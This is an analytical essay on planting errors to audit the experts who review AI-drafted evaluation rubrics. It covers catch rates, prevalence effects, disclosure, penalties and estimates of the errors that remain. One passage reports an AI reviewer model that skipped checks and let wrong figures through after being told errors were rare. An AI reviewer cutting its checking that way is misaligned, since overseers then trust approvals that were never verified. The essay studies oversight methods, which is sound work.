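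With only four errors, the average catch rate depends heavily on which four the researchers chose. Neither account reports how often the physicians made unnecessary or harmful changes to the 14 sound drafts, so it is unclear how well they told good drafts from bad ones. Rubric reviewers can look up one criterion at a time, but a rubric with 30 criteria has far more places where a reviewer could miss an error than a short message does.

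### What reviewers miss when no AI wrote the draft

It is unclear whether automation bias caused these misses, because neither experiment had a control group that reviewed the same errors in work attributed to a person. The experts might have missed just as many in that case. Several journals have tested their peer reviewers with errors planted in scientific papers, which offers a rough comparison.

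Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper accepted by a medical journal, introduced eight weaknesses with the authors' permission, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. According to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), 221 returned a review. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group received the paper as an ordinary assignment, without knowing it was part of a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

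A later trial at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, was larger and also tested training for reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers, which reported randomized trials of ways to organize clinical work. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers independently counted the major errors that each review identified.

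Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper. They found 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, but some had received training by then. The later averages probably overstate how many errors the journal's reviewers as a whole would catch, because people who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 versus 2.67). An audit that relies on volunteers could overstate a project's catch rate in the same way.

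#### Did training help?

After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-taught package and a third had no training. Two to three months later, all three groups reviewed the second paper. The untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 major errors, the workshop group 2.96 and the self-taught group 3.14.

Schroter and colleagues call the benefit of training slight, mainly because the overall quality of the reviews hardly improved. For detection alone, the gain is worth having. The self-taught group caught about 35% of the errors and the untrained group about 24%, and the trained reviewers spent no more time on average. On the third paper, some six months after the training, the two trained groups averaged 3.37 and 3.18 errors caught, against 2.71 for the untrained group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.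 The effect may have faded or may have become too small for the trial to detect.

The trained reviewers may also have become quicker to criticize. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right decision for these flawed papers, but the trial included no sound paper for comparison, so it can't show whether training improved the reviewers' judgment or made them harsher. A project that trains its rubric reviewers should therefore compare both catch rates and false-alarm rates before and after training.

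#### How much did reviewers differ?

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishing, reports that the number of errors *BMJ* reviewers caught in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The extra variation implies that reviewers' true catch rates differed, with a standard deviation of roughly 16 percentage points. If rubric reviewers differed that much, an audit would need to give each of them about 17 independent planted errors to reach a reliability of 0.7, by the planning formula given earlier.

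That number is probably too low. All nine errors were in one paper, so a reviewer who was in a hurry that day would have missed many of them, and those misses would look like a lasting difference in skill. Spreading the errors over several weeks of work would give a fairer estimate.

#### What carries over to rubrics

Peer reviewers write reports in their own words and can notice an error without mentioning it. Some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, but that can't explain all the misses, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found even fewer errors. Reviewers most often found biased randomization, a flaw in how the trial assigned people to groups. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Schroter and colleagues (2008) add that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about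 a study's context.

Rubric reviewers have to approve every line and can't stop after finding a few faults, which should help them catch more. But the peer reviewers missed most of the major errors, even though they were experienced and were checking human work in their own profession. Experts would therefore probably miss many faults in a rubric even if a colleague had drafted it.

How much AI authorship adds to the problem is unknown. The physicians' catch rate of about a third is close to the peer reviewers' rates, but the tasks differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence. A project with both human-written and AI-drafted rubrics could measure this by planting the same kinds of error in both and comparing the catch rates.

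### Is missing content harder to catch than wrong content?

A missing criterion is probably harder to catch than a wrong one, and studies of AI-written medical notes give this some support. In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) review software that drafts clinical records from the audio of consultations. They conclude from simulation studies that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the clinician has to recognize what is absent.

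The same review suggests that omissions are common but individually less dangerous than made-up sentences. In the studies it covers, the software left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts and made up 1.47% of the sentences in its notes. Of the made-up sentences, 44% were judged capable of causing major harm, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. A clinician who suspects an omission can also check the recording or transcript if the clinic keeps it. A rubric reviewer has no full record of what the rubric ought to contain, apart from a reference answer in some projects, so omissions could be harder to find in rubrics than in notes.

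The experiment with patient messages included both wrong and missing content, but it is too small to show whether physicians catch one more often than the other. Five of the 20 physicians flagged the missed ketoacidosis, which Medical Economics describes as an omission, and no more than seven caught any single error. A gap of two physicians could easily be chance. The ketoacidosis draft was also wrong, not just incomplete, because it gave advice about stomach viruses instead of the urgent warning.

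*EduPanel* reports that experts caught 51% of "false positives" and 40% of "false negatives", but in that paper a false negative is a score that is too harsh. The figures suggest that experts objected more readily to undeserved praise than to undeserved criticism. They don't measure how often experts notice missing content. The published summaries of the peer-review experiments don't separate wrong content from missing content either. AI reviewers do seem to have particular trouble with omissions, but people may have different weaknesses.

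An audit could test the question by giving two groups of experts different versions of the same rubric. In the paracetamol example, one group would see a criterion that rewards telling people who feel well after an overdose that they need no medical care, and the other would see no criterion on overdose. Both groups would need the same medical knowledge to repair the rubric, so a large difference in their catch rates would have to come mainly from whether the criterion was false or missing. The false criterion is more harmful because it rewards dangerous advice, but the two errors are much better matched than a misspelled drug name and a missed diagnosis.

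### Why an average catch rate would mislead

The table sets the experiments side by side. For the *BMJ* trial, it gives the result on the first paper, before any training.

| Study | What the reviewers checked | Reviewers | Planted errors | Warning | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EduPanel* | An AI's scores for teaching videos | 12 experts with teaching experience | 26 valid errors among 120 scores | The AI can be wrong; no mention of planted errors | 44% | 10% |
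| Biro and colleagues, as summarized by PcMED Project | AI-drafted replies to patients | 20 primary care physicians | 4 faulty drafts out of 18 | None described | About 33% | None given |
| Schroter and colleagues | Scientific papers by human authors | 607 peer reviewers entered the trial | 9 major errors per paper | The papers were part of a study | 29% | None given |
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn, in the Peer Review Congress abstracts | A scientific paper by human authors | 221 peer reviewers | 8 weaknesses in one paper | Four groups knew of the study; one did not | 25% (median) | None given |

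The simple average of the four catch rates, about 33%, is not a usual catch rate for experts because the studies counted different things. An *EduPanel* expert who rated their agreement with a planted score 2 out of 5 counted as catching the error, even if they did nothing else. A physician who felt uneasy about a draft but sent it anyway counted as missing the error. A peer reviewer had to mention the problem in a written report.

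The errors were not comparable either. Reviewers needed no knowledge from outside the video to catch those in *EduPanel*, while the physicians needed medical knowledge to recognize ketoacidosis. One of the other errors planted for the physicians was a typo. Nobody has graded the four sets of errors on a common scale of difficulty, so a higher catch rate could mean better reviewers or easier errors.

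Weighting the studies by size would make the average worse. The peer-review experiments had hundreds of reviewers and eight or nine errors per paper, so they would supply more than 90% of the individual results, and the average would mostly describe people who were not reviewing AI drafts. Three of the four rows also lack false-alarm rates, so the average couldn't show whether the reviewers were good at telling sound work from faulty work.

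Human review can also work much better than these experiments suggest. O'Kane and colleagues report that it reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many such errors are probably easy to spot. In a test with orthodontic records, one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to say at least ten minutes. A clinician who had just given that instruction could correct it from memory, but an expert reviewing a rubric on an unfamiliar subject would have to know the right figure or look it up.

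To decide how many errors to plant in a first audit, an organizer could reasonably assume that experts will catch 25% to 50% of them, then replace that guess with the catch rate from a pilot. This range suits errors that require real checking. Experts may well catch a larger share of reversed signs or obvious typos, and may catch a smaller share of missing criteria.

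## How do reviewers change when they know that errors are planted?

An expert who works under an audit for months will probably learn that some errors are planted, through a notice, a colleague or an error too obvious to be accidental, such as a wildly wrong dose. Knowing this can change how long they check, which faults they look for and how readily they object. Most of the evidence comes from studies of visual search, in which people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray image. Reading a list of criteria is a different task, so the effects may go in the same direction for rubrics but will probably differ in size.

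### Reviewers miss rare errors more often

People are more likely to miss a target when prevalence, the share of items that contain a target, is low. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed it with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

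The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes seven remedies that the same group tried in 2007, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly and mixing frequent targets with rare ones. The only remedy that helped people detect rare targets was showing them short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

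Professional training doesn't remove the effect either. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found it in professional screeners who had just finished their training.

How rare targets are seems to affect two decisions, which *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes as thresholds: how much evidence a searcher needs before calling something a target, and how long to look before giving up. A rubric reviewer who seldom finds a false dose might therefore explain away a suspicious number, or approve the draft before reaching it.

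Habit and boredom may add to this. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some searchers get so used to reporting no target that they do it too quickly. An expert who has just approved 40 criteria in a row could likewise approve the next one too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and they blame most of the misses on wandering attention.

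#### Prevalence of what?

People seem to respond to how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often any target appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognize, but difficulty alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

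In rubric review, this could mean that experts become good at fixing vague wording, which is common in AI drafts, but remain poor at noticing rare errors such as an incorrect dose. Medical imaging has a similar problem. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* points out that the lesions most likely to become fatal are generally among the rarest.

Planting errors makes them more frequent. Suppose a false dose occurs naturally in one draft in 100, and the organizer plants one in every fifth draft. The expert now encounters false doses about 20 times as often as usual, so the audit will probably overstate the share they would catch in unaudited work.

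It is also unclear whether reviewers respond to the prevalence of errors per draft or per criterion. If each draft has 20 criteria and the organizer plants one wrong criterion in half of the drafts, the prevalence is 50% per draft but only 2.5% per criterion. Nobody seems to have tested which of these matters to reviewers of long texts.

### More catches, or just more objections?

If planted errors make experts catch more errors, the experts may have become more sensitive to them, or they may simply object more often. Visual search research mostly supports the second explanation. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing low target prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). People were on average 1.80 standard deviations more reluctant to report a target at low prevalence. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which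 could be due to chance.

The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is often a sign that weak results went unpublished. The effect also occurs in the other direction. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target.

When natural errors are rare, objecting more often can add many false objections for each extra error caught. If Ada, the invented reviewer, became as ready to object as Ben, her catch rate would rise from 65% to about 82% and her false-alarm rate from 6% to 15%. In 100 drafts with 2,000 criteria, 20 of them wrong, she would catch about three more errors and make nearly 180 more false objections. That could be worthwhile if the three errors are dangerous doses and a colleague can dismiss a false objection in seconds, but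 not if the errors are vague adjectives.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time and one category became rare. Without feedback on their answers, people widened that category to include items they would earlier have left out. Rubric review is similar in some ways, since experts judge one criterion at a time and seldom hear whether they were right. An expert who hardly ever sees a truly vague criterion might start calling acceptable wording vague. This is less likely to happen with a dosing interval, which the expert can look up.

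Organizers should track false alarms separately for each kind of error. As drafts improve, experts could miss more false facts while objecting to more harmless wording, and a single false-alarm rate would hide the difference.

### Feedback and experience of failure

Planted errors can improve detection of rare targets without an obvious rise in false alarms, at least in a simple task. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Some blocks also included 50 extra displays with known answers, and after each of these the screen showed whether there was a T and where. With the extra displays mixed in, students found more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

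In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, 81 students looked for two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Some students received feedback on the planted displays, while the others had no way to tell them from ordinary ones. The planted displays raised the hit rate for the frequently planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%. The benefit did not depend significantly on feedback, so they conclude that the planted displays helped mainly by making the target seem more common.

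If so, secretly planted errors can also change how reviewers behave, because an expert who finds several false doses will expect more, even if nobody has said that errors were planted. The students who got feedback did better overall, but the study found no clear sign that their advantage was limited to blocks with planted displays, so the advantage may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

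False alarms were too rare in these experiments for Becker and colleagues to calculate sensitivity. They suggest testing harder tasks, in which people have more opportunity to raise false alarms. Rubric review is harder than the task in these experiments, which was to find a letter T.

#### Feedback on everything can backfire

Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they received feedback after every trial. When almost every item is sound, feedback on every item mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback given only on planted errors still helps because it reminds people that there are errors.

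An organizer who discloses seeds should therefore explain each one, caught or missed, but avoid sending "this draft had no planted errors" after every draft without seeds. Summaries after a batch may be safer than messages after each draft, because Caruso and colleagues found that such summaries had no reliable effect on response bias. But all six of their estimates for summaries come from one publication.

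#### Seeing the machine fail

Seeing a machine fail can also make people check it more. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had not, though still not completely. For rubric reviewers, the equivalent would be a training session with real model errors, including some that earlier experts had approved. This might work better than a general warning that AI can make mistakes. *EduPanel*'s experts received such a warning and still missed more than half of the planted errors.

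#### Does training last?

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared training at the start with regular testing. Crowd workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. Some photographs were visible gold questions, where the worker saw the correct boxes and a score immediately after answering. The score measured how well the worker's boxes overlapped the correct ones, and a missed face counted as zero.

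| When workers got gold questions | Consequence | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 73.7% |
| At the start | Warning of exclusion from future tasks | 75.5% |
| Regularly, about one task in five | Warning of exclusion from future tasks | 75.5% |
| Often at first, then less often | Warning of exclusion from future tasks | 75.7% |
| Regularly, about one task in five | Bonus for good scores | 74.7% |
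| Often at first, then less often, with extra questions after a failure | Bonuses, possible exclusion and a running score on the screen | 79.3% |

The average scores for early and regular testing are almost identical. But when workers had gold questions only at the start, quality declined as they completed more tasks, while it stayed steady if the questions continued. This favors spreading planted errors over a project instead of using them all in an entrance test.

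The study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of consequences, because every group with gold questions also had a warning or a bonus. The most successful version changed several things at once, so it is unclear which helped. Many workers also left after a few tasks when they were given gold questions, so part of the gain may have come from a change in who was left. In a project with only five cardiologists, losing two would seriously hurt the project even if the average catch rate rose.

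### Experts may learn to look for the seeds

An expert's catch rate may rise because they have learned what kinds of errors the organizer tends to plant, not because they find more natural errors. Becker and colleagues tested this by planting only one of the two letters that students were looking for. Detection improved for that letter but not for the other. When the researchers planted both letters in different proportions, detection of each letter improved more when it made up a larger share of those planted.

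Eye tracking suggested that this happened because the students had learned which shapes to check first. In displays without a target, their first dozen or so glances went more often to shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter. Experts who keep finding altered doses may likewise check the numbers first, which won't help them notice that nothing in the rubric covers overdose. With only ten minutes per draft, this habit could also leave them less time to think about omissions, although the students did not become significantly worse at finding the unplanted letter.

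The seeds should therefore cover every kind of error the organizer wants experts to find, including deletions and whole drafts built on a false premise. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied examples from one broad category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might improve detection of the whole category, but they have not tested this. Planting wrong doses might similarly help experts find wrong dosing intervals, but probably not missing criteria.

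Experts may also recognize individual seeds. Research on crowd work has found that workers can recognize gold questions when the set is small and reused. An organizer should retire a seed once an expert has seen its answer, and add new seeds throughout the project. Changing only the drug in an old seed does little to prevent recognition, because an expert may still remember the error.

To check whether experts recognize reused seeds, the organizer can mix new seeds with used ones of similar difficulty. If an expert catches 34 of 40 used seeds but only 26 of 40 new ones, the 20-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 18 points, so recognition is a plausible explanation. The catch rate on the new seeds then better reflects the expert's current skill. Pooling results from several experts would give a clearer answer. The comparison would also help the organizer interpret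 rising catch rates, which airports could not do with their TIP results.

### Stopping after the first find

An expert who has found one error may feel that the job is done. Health Imaging calls this satisfaction of search, as when a baggage screener finds one prohibited item and moves on to the next bag, or a doctor notices signs of pneumonia and misses a tumor in the same image. In the paracetamol rubric with two planted errors, an expert might restore the 4-hour interval, feel satisfied, and approve a rubric that still omits overdose.

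The face-labeling study gives related evidence that people can leave targets unmarked even after finding several and knowing that more are likely. Its photographs contained between one and 14 faces, and workers found a smaller share of the faces as the number rose. Crowded photographs also take more work and have smaller faces, so this result does not show that finding one face caused workers to miss another.

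An audit can test whether rubric reviewers stop looking for errors after they find one, even though they must approve every line. The organizer plants the same error alone in some drafts and with a more obvious error in others, then assigns the drafts to experts at random. If experts catch the less obvious error less often when the other is present, finding the obvious one probably distracts them or makes them stop looking.

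This effect could make an audit harmful. Suppose a draft contains one natural error and the organizer adds an obvious seed. If the expert catches the seed, relaxes, and misses the natural error, restoring the seeded line won't correct the error that was missed. Specialists should therefore check at least a sample of drafts to compare how many natural errors experts corrected with and without a seed.

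Disclosure can cause a similar mistake. If experts receive a message whenever they catch or miss a seed, they may take the absence of a message to mean that the draft is sound, when it means only that the organizer planted no errors in it. After catching a seed, an expert could be reminded that the model's own errors may remain and then recheck the draft without the seed, as airport screeners recheck a bag once the projected item is removed.

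### What reviewers believe about the error rate

Telling reviewers anything about planted errors also gives them some idea of how many errors to expect. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer that made fewer lookups when it believed errors were rare also missed more of them. Given the true error rate of 30%, it checked something in each of 40 short financial briefs and let no wrong figures through. Given a false rate of 3% for the same briefs, it checked nothing in 29 of them and left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs.

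The reviewer model corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that would expose the error, so all of its misses came from not checking. Telling it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested one model and no people. The instructions also set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so a full check was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The model was mostly doing that arithmetic, whereas an expert also has a reputation and a conscience to consider, and perhaps a patient. We don't know whether experts would also check less after hearing that a drafting model is 97% accurate, but an audit could easily test this.

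The paper also has a mathematical model of what a wrong belief costs. If a reviewer thinks the error rate is *m* times lower than it really is, the expected loss per draft is

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present. The loss includes the later cost of errors that get through. With κ at 5 minutes, believing the rate to be ten times too low costs about 34 minutes per draft, while believing it to be ten times too high costs only about 7. The formula assumes that errors are common enough to make some checking worthwhile under either belief. It suggests that an organizer who doesn't know the error rate should say so and not quote a reassuring estimate.

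### What if the expert asks a model?

An expert under pressure to find planted errors may paste the draft into a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. The catch rate then measures the expert and the chatbot together, or mostly the chatbot if the expert accepts whatever it flags.

That isn't necessarily cheating. If the project allows such help in ordinary reviews, the audit should allow it too and measure the combined catch rate. But that rate is weak evidence of what the expert would notice alone, and it may overstate how well the expert and chatbot together catch natural errors. A chatbot related to the drafting model could make the same mistakes as that model and still spot a dosing interval that a person has altered. Chatbots may also help least with omissions, which were the only planted errors that every AI system missed in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*.

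Before the audit, the organizer can run the altered drafts through a few common models and record which planted errors they catch. Suppose they catch 24 of 40. An expert who catches 26 would be expected to catch about 16 of those 24 and 10 of the other 16 if their catches were unrelated to the models'. If the expert catches all 24 and only two of the others, they may have relied heavily on a model. But some errors are easy for everyone, so the pattern is a reason to ask the expert rather than accuse them. It is simpler to have experts state which tools they used, and not to penalize honest answers.

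### Secret, announced or disclosed?

#### Secret audits

Secrecy helps measurement because experts cannot prepare for a test they don't know about. It suits a short pilot meant to find out how reviews currently work. This advantage shrinks over time, because finding planted errors changes what experts expect even if they never learn where the errors came from.

Secret audits do more harm in a long project. Experts put their names to rubrics that the organizer has deliberately falsified, and they learn nothing from the errors they miss. If they discover the practice by accident, they may reasonably wonder what else the organizer has hidden. The organizer also records their performance without their agreement. If a secret pilot is unavoidable, the organizer should tell participants afterwards, let them withdraw their results, and not use any results against them.

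#### Audits announced in general

The organizer can instead tell experts before they join that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which drafts or how many. Experts can then consent to the audit, and their consent should cover what the organizer records, who sees the results and what consequences the results can have. *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?* surveyed radiologists' attitudes to using fictional patients as a quality check, and a project could similarly ask its experts for their views before it starts planting errors.

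The argument against announcing planted errors is that experts will be unusually careful. This is a serious problem if the organizer announces a single week of testing and then uses the catch rate to describe the rest of the year. It matters less if planting continues throughout the project, because experts then always work knowing that errors may be planted. Godlee, Gale and Martyn's peer reviewers did not do significantly better when they knew of the study, but knowing that errors are planted could have a stronger effect.

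A notice may also become less effective if experts rarely find errors. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* reports that people search differently depending on whether they learn about prevalence from experience or from instructions. An organizer therefore shouldn't assume that one sentence in a contract will keep experts alert for a year.

#### Immediate disclosure after each seed

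Disclosing each seed as soon as the expert submits the draft is probably best for learning, because the expert still remembers the line, can see why it was wrong and can dispute it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted TIP detected more threats than those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Those results don't separate the effect of disclosure from TIP's other effects, but they are encouraging about how professionals respond to TIP.

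Disclosure makes measurement worse, though, because experts learn something about the next seed from each message. By the fortieth seed, they are reviewing differently than they did at the first. Disclosure also uses up seeds quickly, and telling experts about an error before asking why they missed it can spoil their answers.

For a long project, the best compromise seems to be announcing the audit in general terms and disclosing the seeded errors after each batch. Experts agree to the audit in advance, review a batch of perhaps ten drafts without interruption, answer the follow-up questions and then see every seed with its source. The organizer should report results from the first batch separately, since later batches also reflect what experts have learned. No experiment has compared these policies for rubric reviewers. A project with enough experts could randomly assign them to different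 policies and compare how many natural errors they correct.

Planting errors may not be the best use of money if the only aim is to catch more real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. A second reviewer costs more per draft but gives every draft a second check.

### Are penalties fair?

Penalizing experts requires more evidence than most audits can provide. Suppose that an expert must catch at least five of ten planted errors to keep working alone. Someone who catches 65% of errors on average would fail about 9% of the time. In a pool of 20 such experts, about two would fail by bad luck.

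Rules based on streaks are worse. The last version of the face-labeling task could exclude workers who failed three gold questions in a row, but only if their average score was also too low. Without that second condition, the rule would be harsh, because an expert who catches 65% of planted errors has about a 70% chance of missing three in a row at some point in a set of 40.

Experts may ignore an audit that has no consequences. Hettiachchi and colleagues added stronger consequences to their final design because a handful of workers had disregarded the earlier feedback and kept producing poor work. A reviewer who repeatedly approves dangerous criteria shouldn't keep reviewing alone, even if nobody can estimate their catch rate precisely. The consequence can be a second reviewer or extra training, which does little harm to someone who was merely unlucky. Bonuses may also work as well as threats,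 since the crowd workers who could earn a bonus did not score significantly differently from those who received a warning.

Bonuses and penalties should depend on false alarms as well as catches. If experts lose money for missing a seed but not for making a sound criterion worse, their safest choice is to object to everything. Experts also need a way to contest a seed before it counts, as Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend for flawed gold questions. Otherwise, a penalty could teach experts who know of a legitimate exception to guess what the organizer wants.

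## How far should a catch rate raise trust in an approved rubric?

A catch rate measures how well reviewers find errors, but people who use a rubric need to know how many errors are still in it. That depends on how many natural errors the drafts contained and what share of them the reviewers removed. Suppose one team catches 90% of the 500 errors in 100 drafts, and a second team catches 60% of the 50 errors in another 100. The first team leaves 50 errors and the second leaves 20, so the second team's approved rubrics are better despite its lower catch rate.

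Software engineers work with the same two quantities, which *Facing the Facts* (2008), a paper on errors in software and spreadsheets, calls injected defects and defect removal efficiency. The paper notes that the number of injected defects can only be estimated. A seeded-error audit can supply that estimate if the project also logs its reviewers' ordinary corrections.

### Estimating the errors that remain

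The method comes from software testing, where Mills proposed it in 1972. One member of a team plants errors in a program and another searches for errors. Let S be the number of seeded errors and *s* the number caught. Let N be the unknown number of natural errors and *n* the number that the reviewers corrected. If reviewers find both kinds equally often, then

*n* ÷ N ≈ *s* ÷ S

and therefore

N ≈ *n* ÷ (*s* ÷ S)

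The number of natural errors in the drafts is roughly the number corrected, *n*, divided by the catch rate. Subtracting *n* from that total gives the number of errors that escaped.

Suppose reviewers check 100 rubrics with 20 criteria each. They correct 60 naturally occurring wrong criteria and catch 60% of the seeded ones. The drafts then contained about 60 ÷ 0.60 = 100 naturally occurring wrong criteria, of which about 40 escaped. That is 2% of the 2,000 criteria. If errors are independent, about 67% of the rubrics (0.98²⁰) have no wrong criteria left. If errors cluster, more rubrics will be clean, but the others will contain more errors each. For example, all 40 could be in ten rubrics, which would leave 90 clean.

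The organizer has to count catches and corrections by the same rule. Only correct repairs should count, since a badly repaired line is still wrong. Specialists also need to confirm that the 60 corrections fixed real errors. If 20 of them were needless changes to sound criteria, the estimate falls to 67 natural errors, of which 27 escaped.

The estimate also ignores errors that reviewers add. With Ada's false-alarm rate of 6%, reviewers would change 114 of the 1,900 sound criteria. If one in ten of those changes made a criterion wrong, the approved rubrics would contain about 11 more errors than estimated.

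#### If natural errors are harder to find

The calculation assumes that seeded and natural errors are equally easy to find, but the airport evidence suggests that planted items can be easier. This table shows how the result changes if they are. In every row, the reviewers have corrected 60 natural errors and caught 60% of the seeds.

| Share of natural errors caught | Natural errors in the drafts | Escaped errors | Share of all criteria | Rubrics with no wrong criterion |
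|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80 | 20 | 1% | 82% |
| 60% (same as seeds) | 100 | 40 | 2% | 67% |
| 45% | 133 | 73 | 3.7% | 47% |
| 30% | 200 | 140 | 7% | 23% |

If reviewers find natural errors only half as often as seeded ones, they miss 140 errors instead of 40, and fewer than a quarter of the rubrics are free of missed errors. The organizer can't determine from the audit alone which row is right.

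Software researchers have long known about this problem. In *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a set of lecture notes, Cameron (2013) says the conclusion holds only if the seeds are representative of actual faults. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure this in an image-recognition system. According to *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), error seeding has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain, but not hard ones. If the same is true of rubrics, the estimate would be more believable for vague wording than for a false premise that affects the whole draft.

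*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) takes a more favorable view. It concerns fuzzers, which test software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. In mutation analysis, researchers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, and count how many changes the tests miss. The paper argues that this count closely tracks the number of real defects left, at least well enough to rank programs. But the argument relies on making every possible small change, and on the hypothesis that tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. An organizer can plant only a few of the possible errors in a rubric, and a reviewer who catches a wrong dosing interval by looking it up may not notice that the whole rubric answers the wrong question. So even this favorable view supports using catch rates to rank batches more than it supports the figure of 40.

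#### How precise is the figure of 40?

The estimate would be uncertain even if seeded errors and the draft's own errors were equally easy to find. Suppose the 60% catch rate came from 24 of 40 seeds. Its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 45% to 74%, so the same 60 corrections would be consistent with about 21 to 75 escaped errors.

Chance also affects how many natural errors the reviewers found. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method from the test results. An approximate calculation that allows for both sources of chance gives roughly 15 to 85 escaped errors, or 0.8% to 4.3% of criteria. At those rates, between 42% and 86% of the rubrics would have no wrong criteria.

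If reviewers caught the same share of 400 planted errors instead of 40, the estimated number of escaped errors would narrow to between 33 and 49, counting only uncertainty about the catch rate. But more seeds of the same kind wouldn't show whether natural errors are harder to find, and 140 escaped errors would be far outside even the wider range from 40 seeds. Once an audit has a few dozen seeds, making them more realistic will often improve the estimate more than adding similar ones.

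### Missing criteria need their own estimate

The 40 escaped errors, 2% of the 2,000 criteria, are all wrong criteria. Missing criteria need a separate calculation because reviewers may find them less often and because they are not among the 2,000, so they can't be reported as a percentage of that total. The organizer can instead report the number of missing criteria per rubric.

Suppose the reviewers repaired 6 of 20 seeded deletions, or 30%, and also added 15 criteria that specialists judge to be necessary and that the model had left out. That implies the drafts had 15 ÷ 0.30 = 50 omissions, of which the reviewers missed 35, or 0.35 per rubric. If the missed omissions are spread at random, about 70% of rubrics have no necessary criteria missing. If wrong and missing criteria also occur independently, about 47% of rubrics (0.67 × 0.70) are free of both. With only 20 seeded deletions, the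 catch rate could be between 15% and 52%, so the reviewers could have missed between 14 and 88 omissions.

Pooling the two types is risky because the overall catch rate depends on the mix of seeds. If the organizer had planted 10 wrong criteria and 50 deletions, the same reviewers would have caught 21 of 60, and the pooled estimate would be 139 escaped errors, compared with 75 (40 plus 35) when the two types are estimated separately.

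### An escaped error in an evaluation

How many escaped errors are acceptable depends on what the rubric is for. In an evaluation, an escaped error makes some scores too high or too low. If the 20 criteria in each rubric carry equal weight, one wrong criterion can shift an answer's score by up to 5 percentage points, and 40 wrong criteria across 100 questions can shift the average by up to 2 points. The ranking may not change if every model's average shifts by about the same amount, but two models whose averages are 1 point apart could swap places if the errors affect them differently.

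An average catch rate can hide the more serious misses. Someone who uses a medical benchmark to decide whether a chatbot is safe may depend on a few criteria about overdoses or drug interactions, and one false criterion among them could matter more than ten formatting errors. In *C2* (2026), a paper on judges that use machine-written rubrics, low-quality rubrics made a judge less accurate than it was with no rubric.

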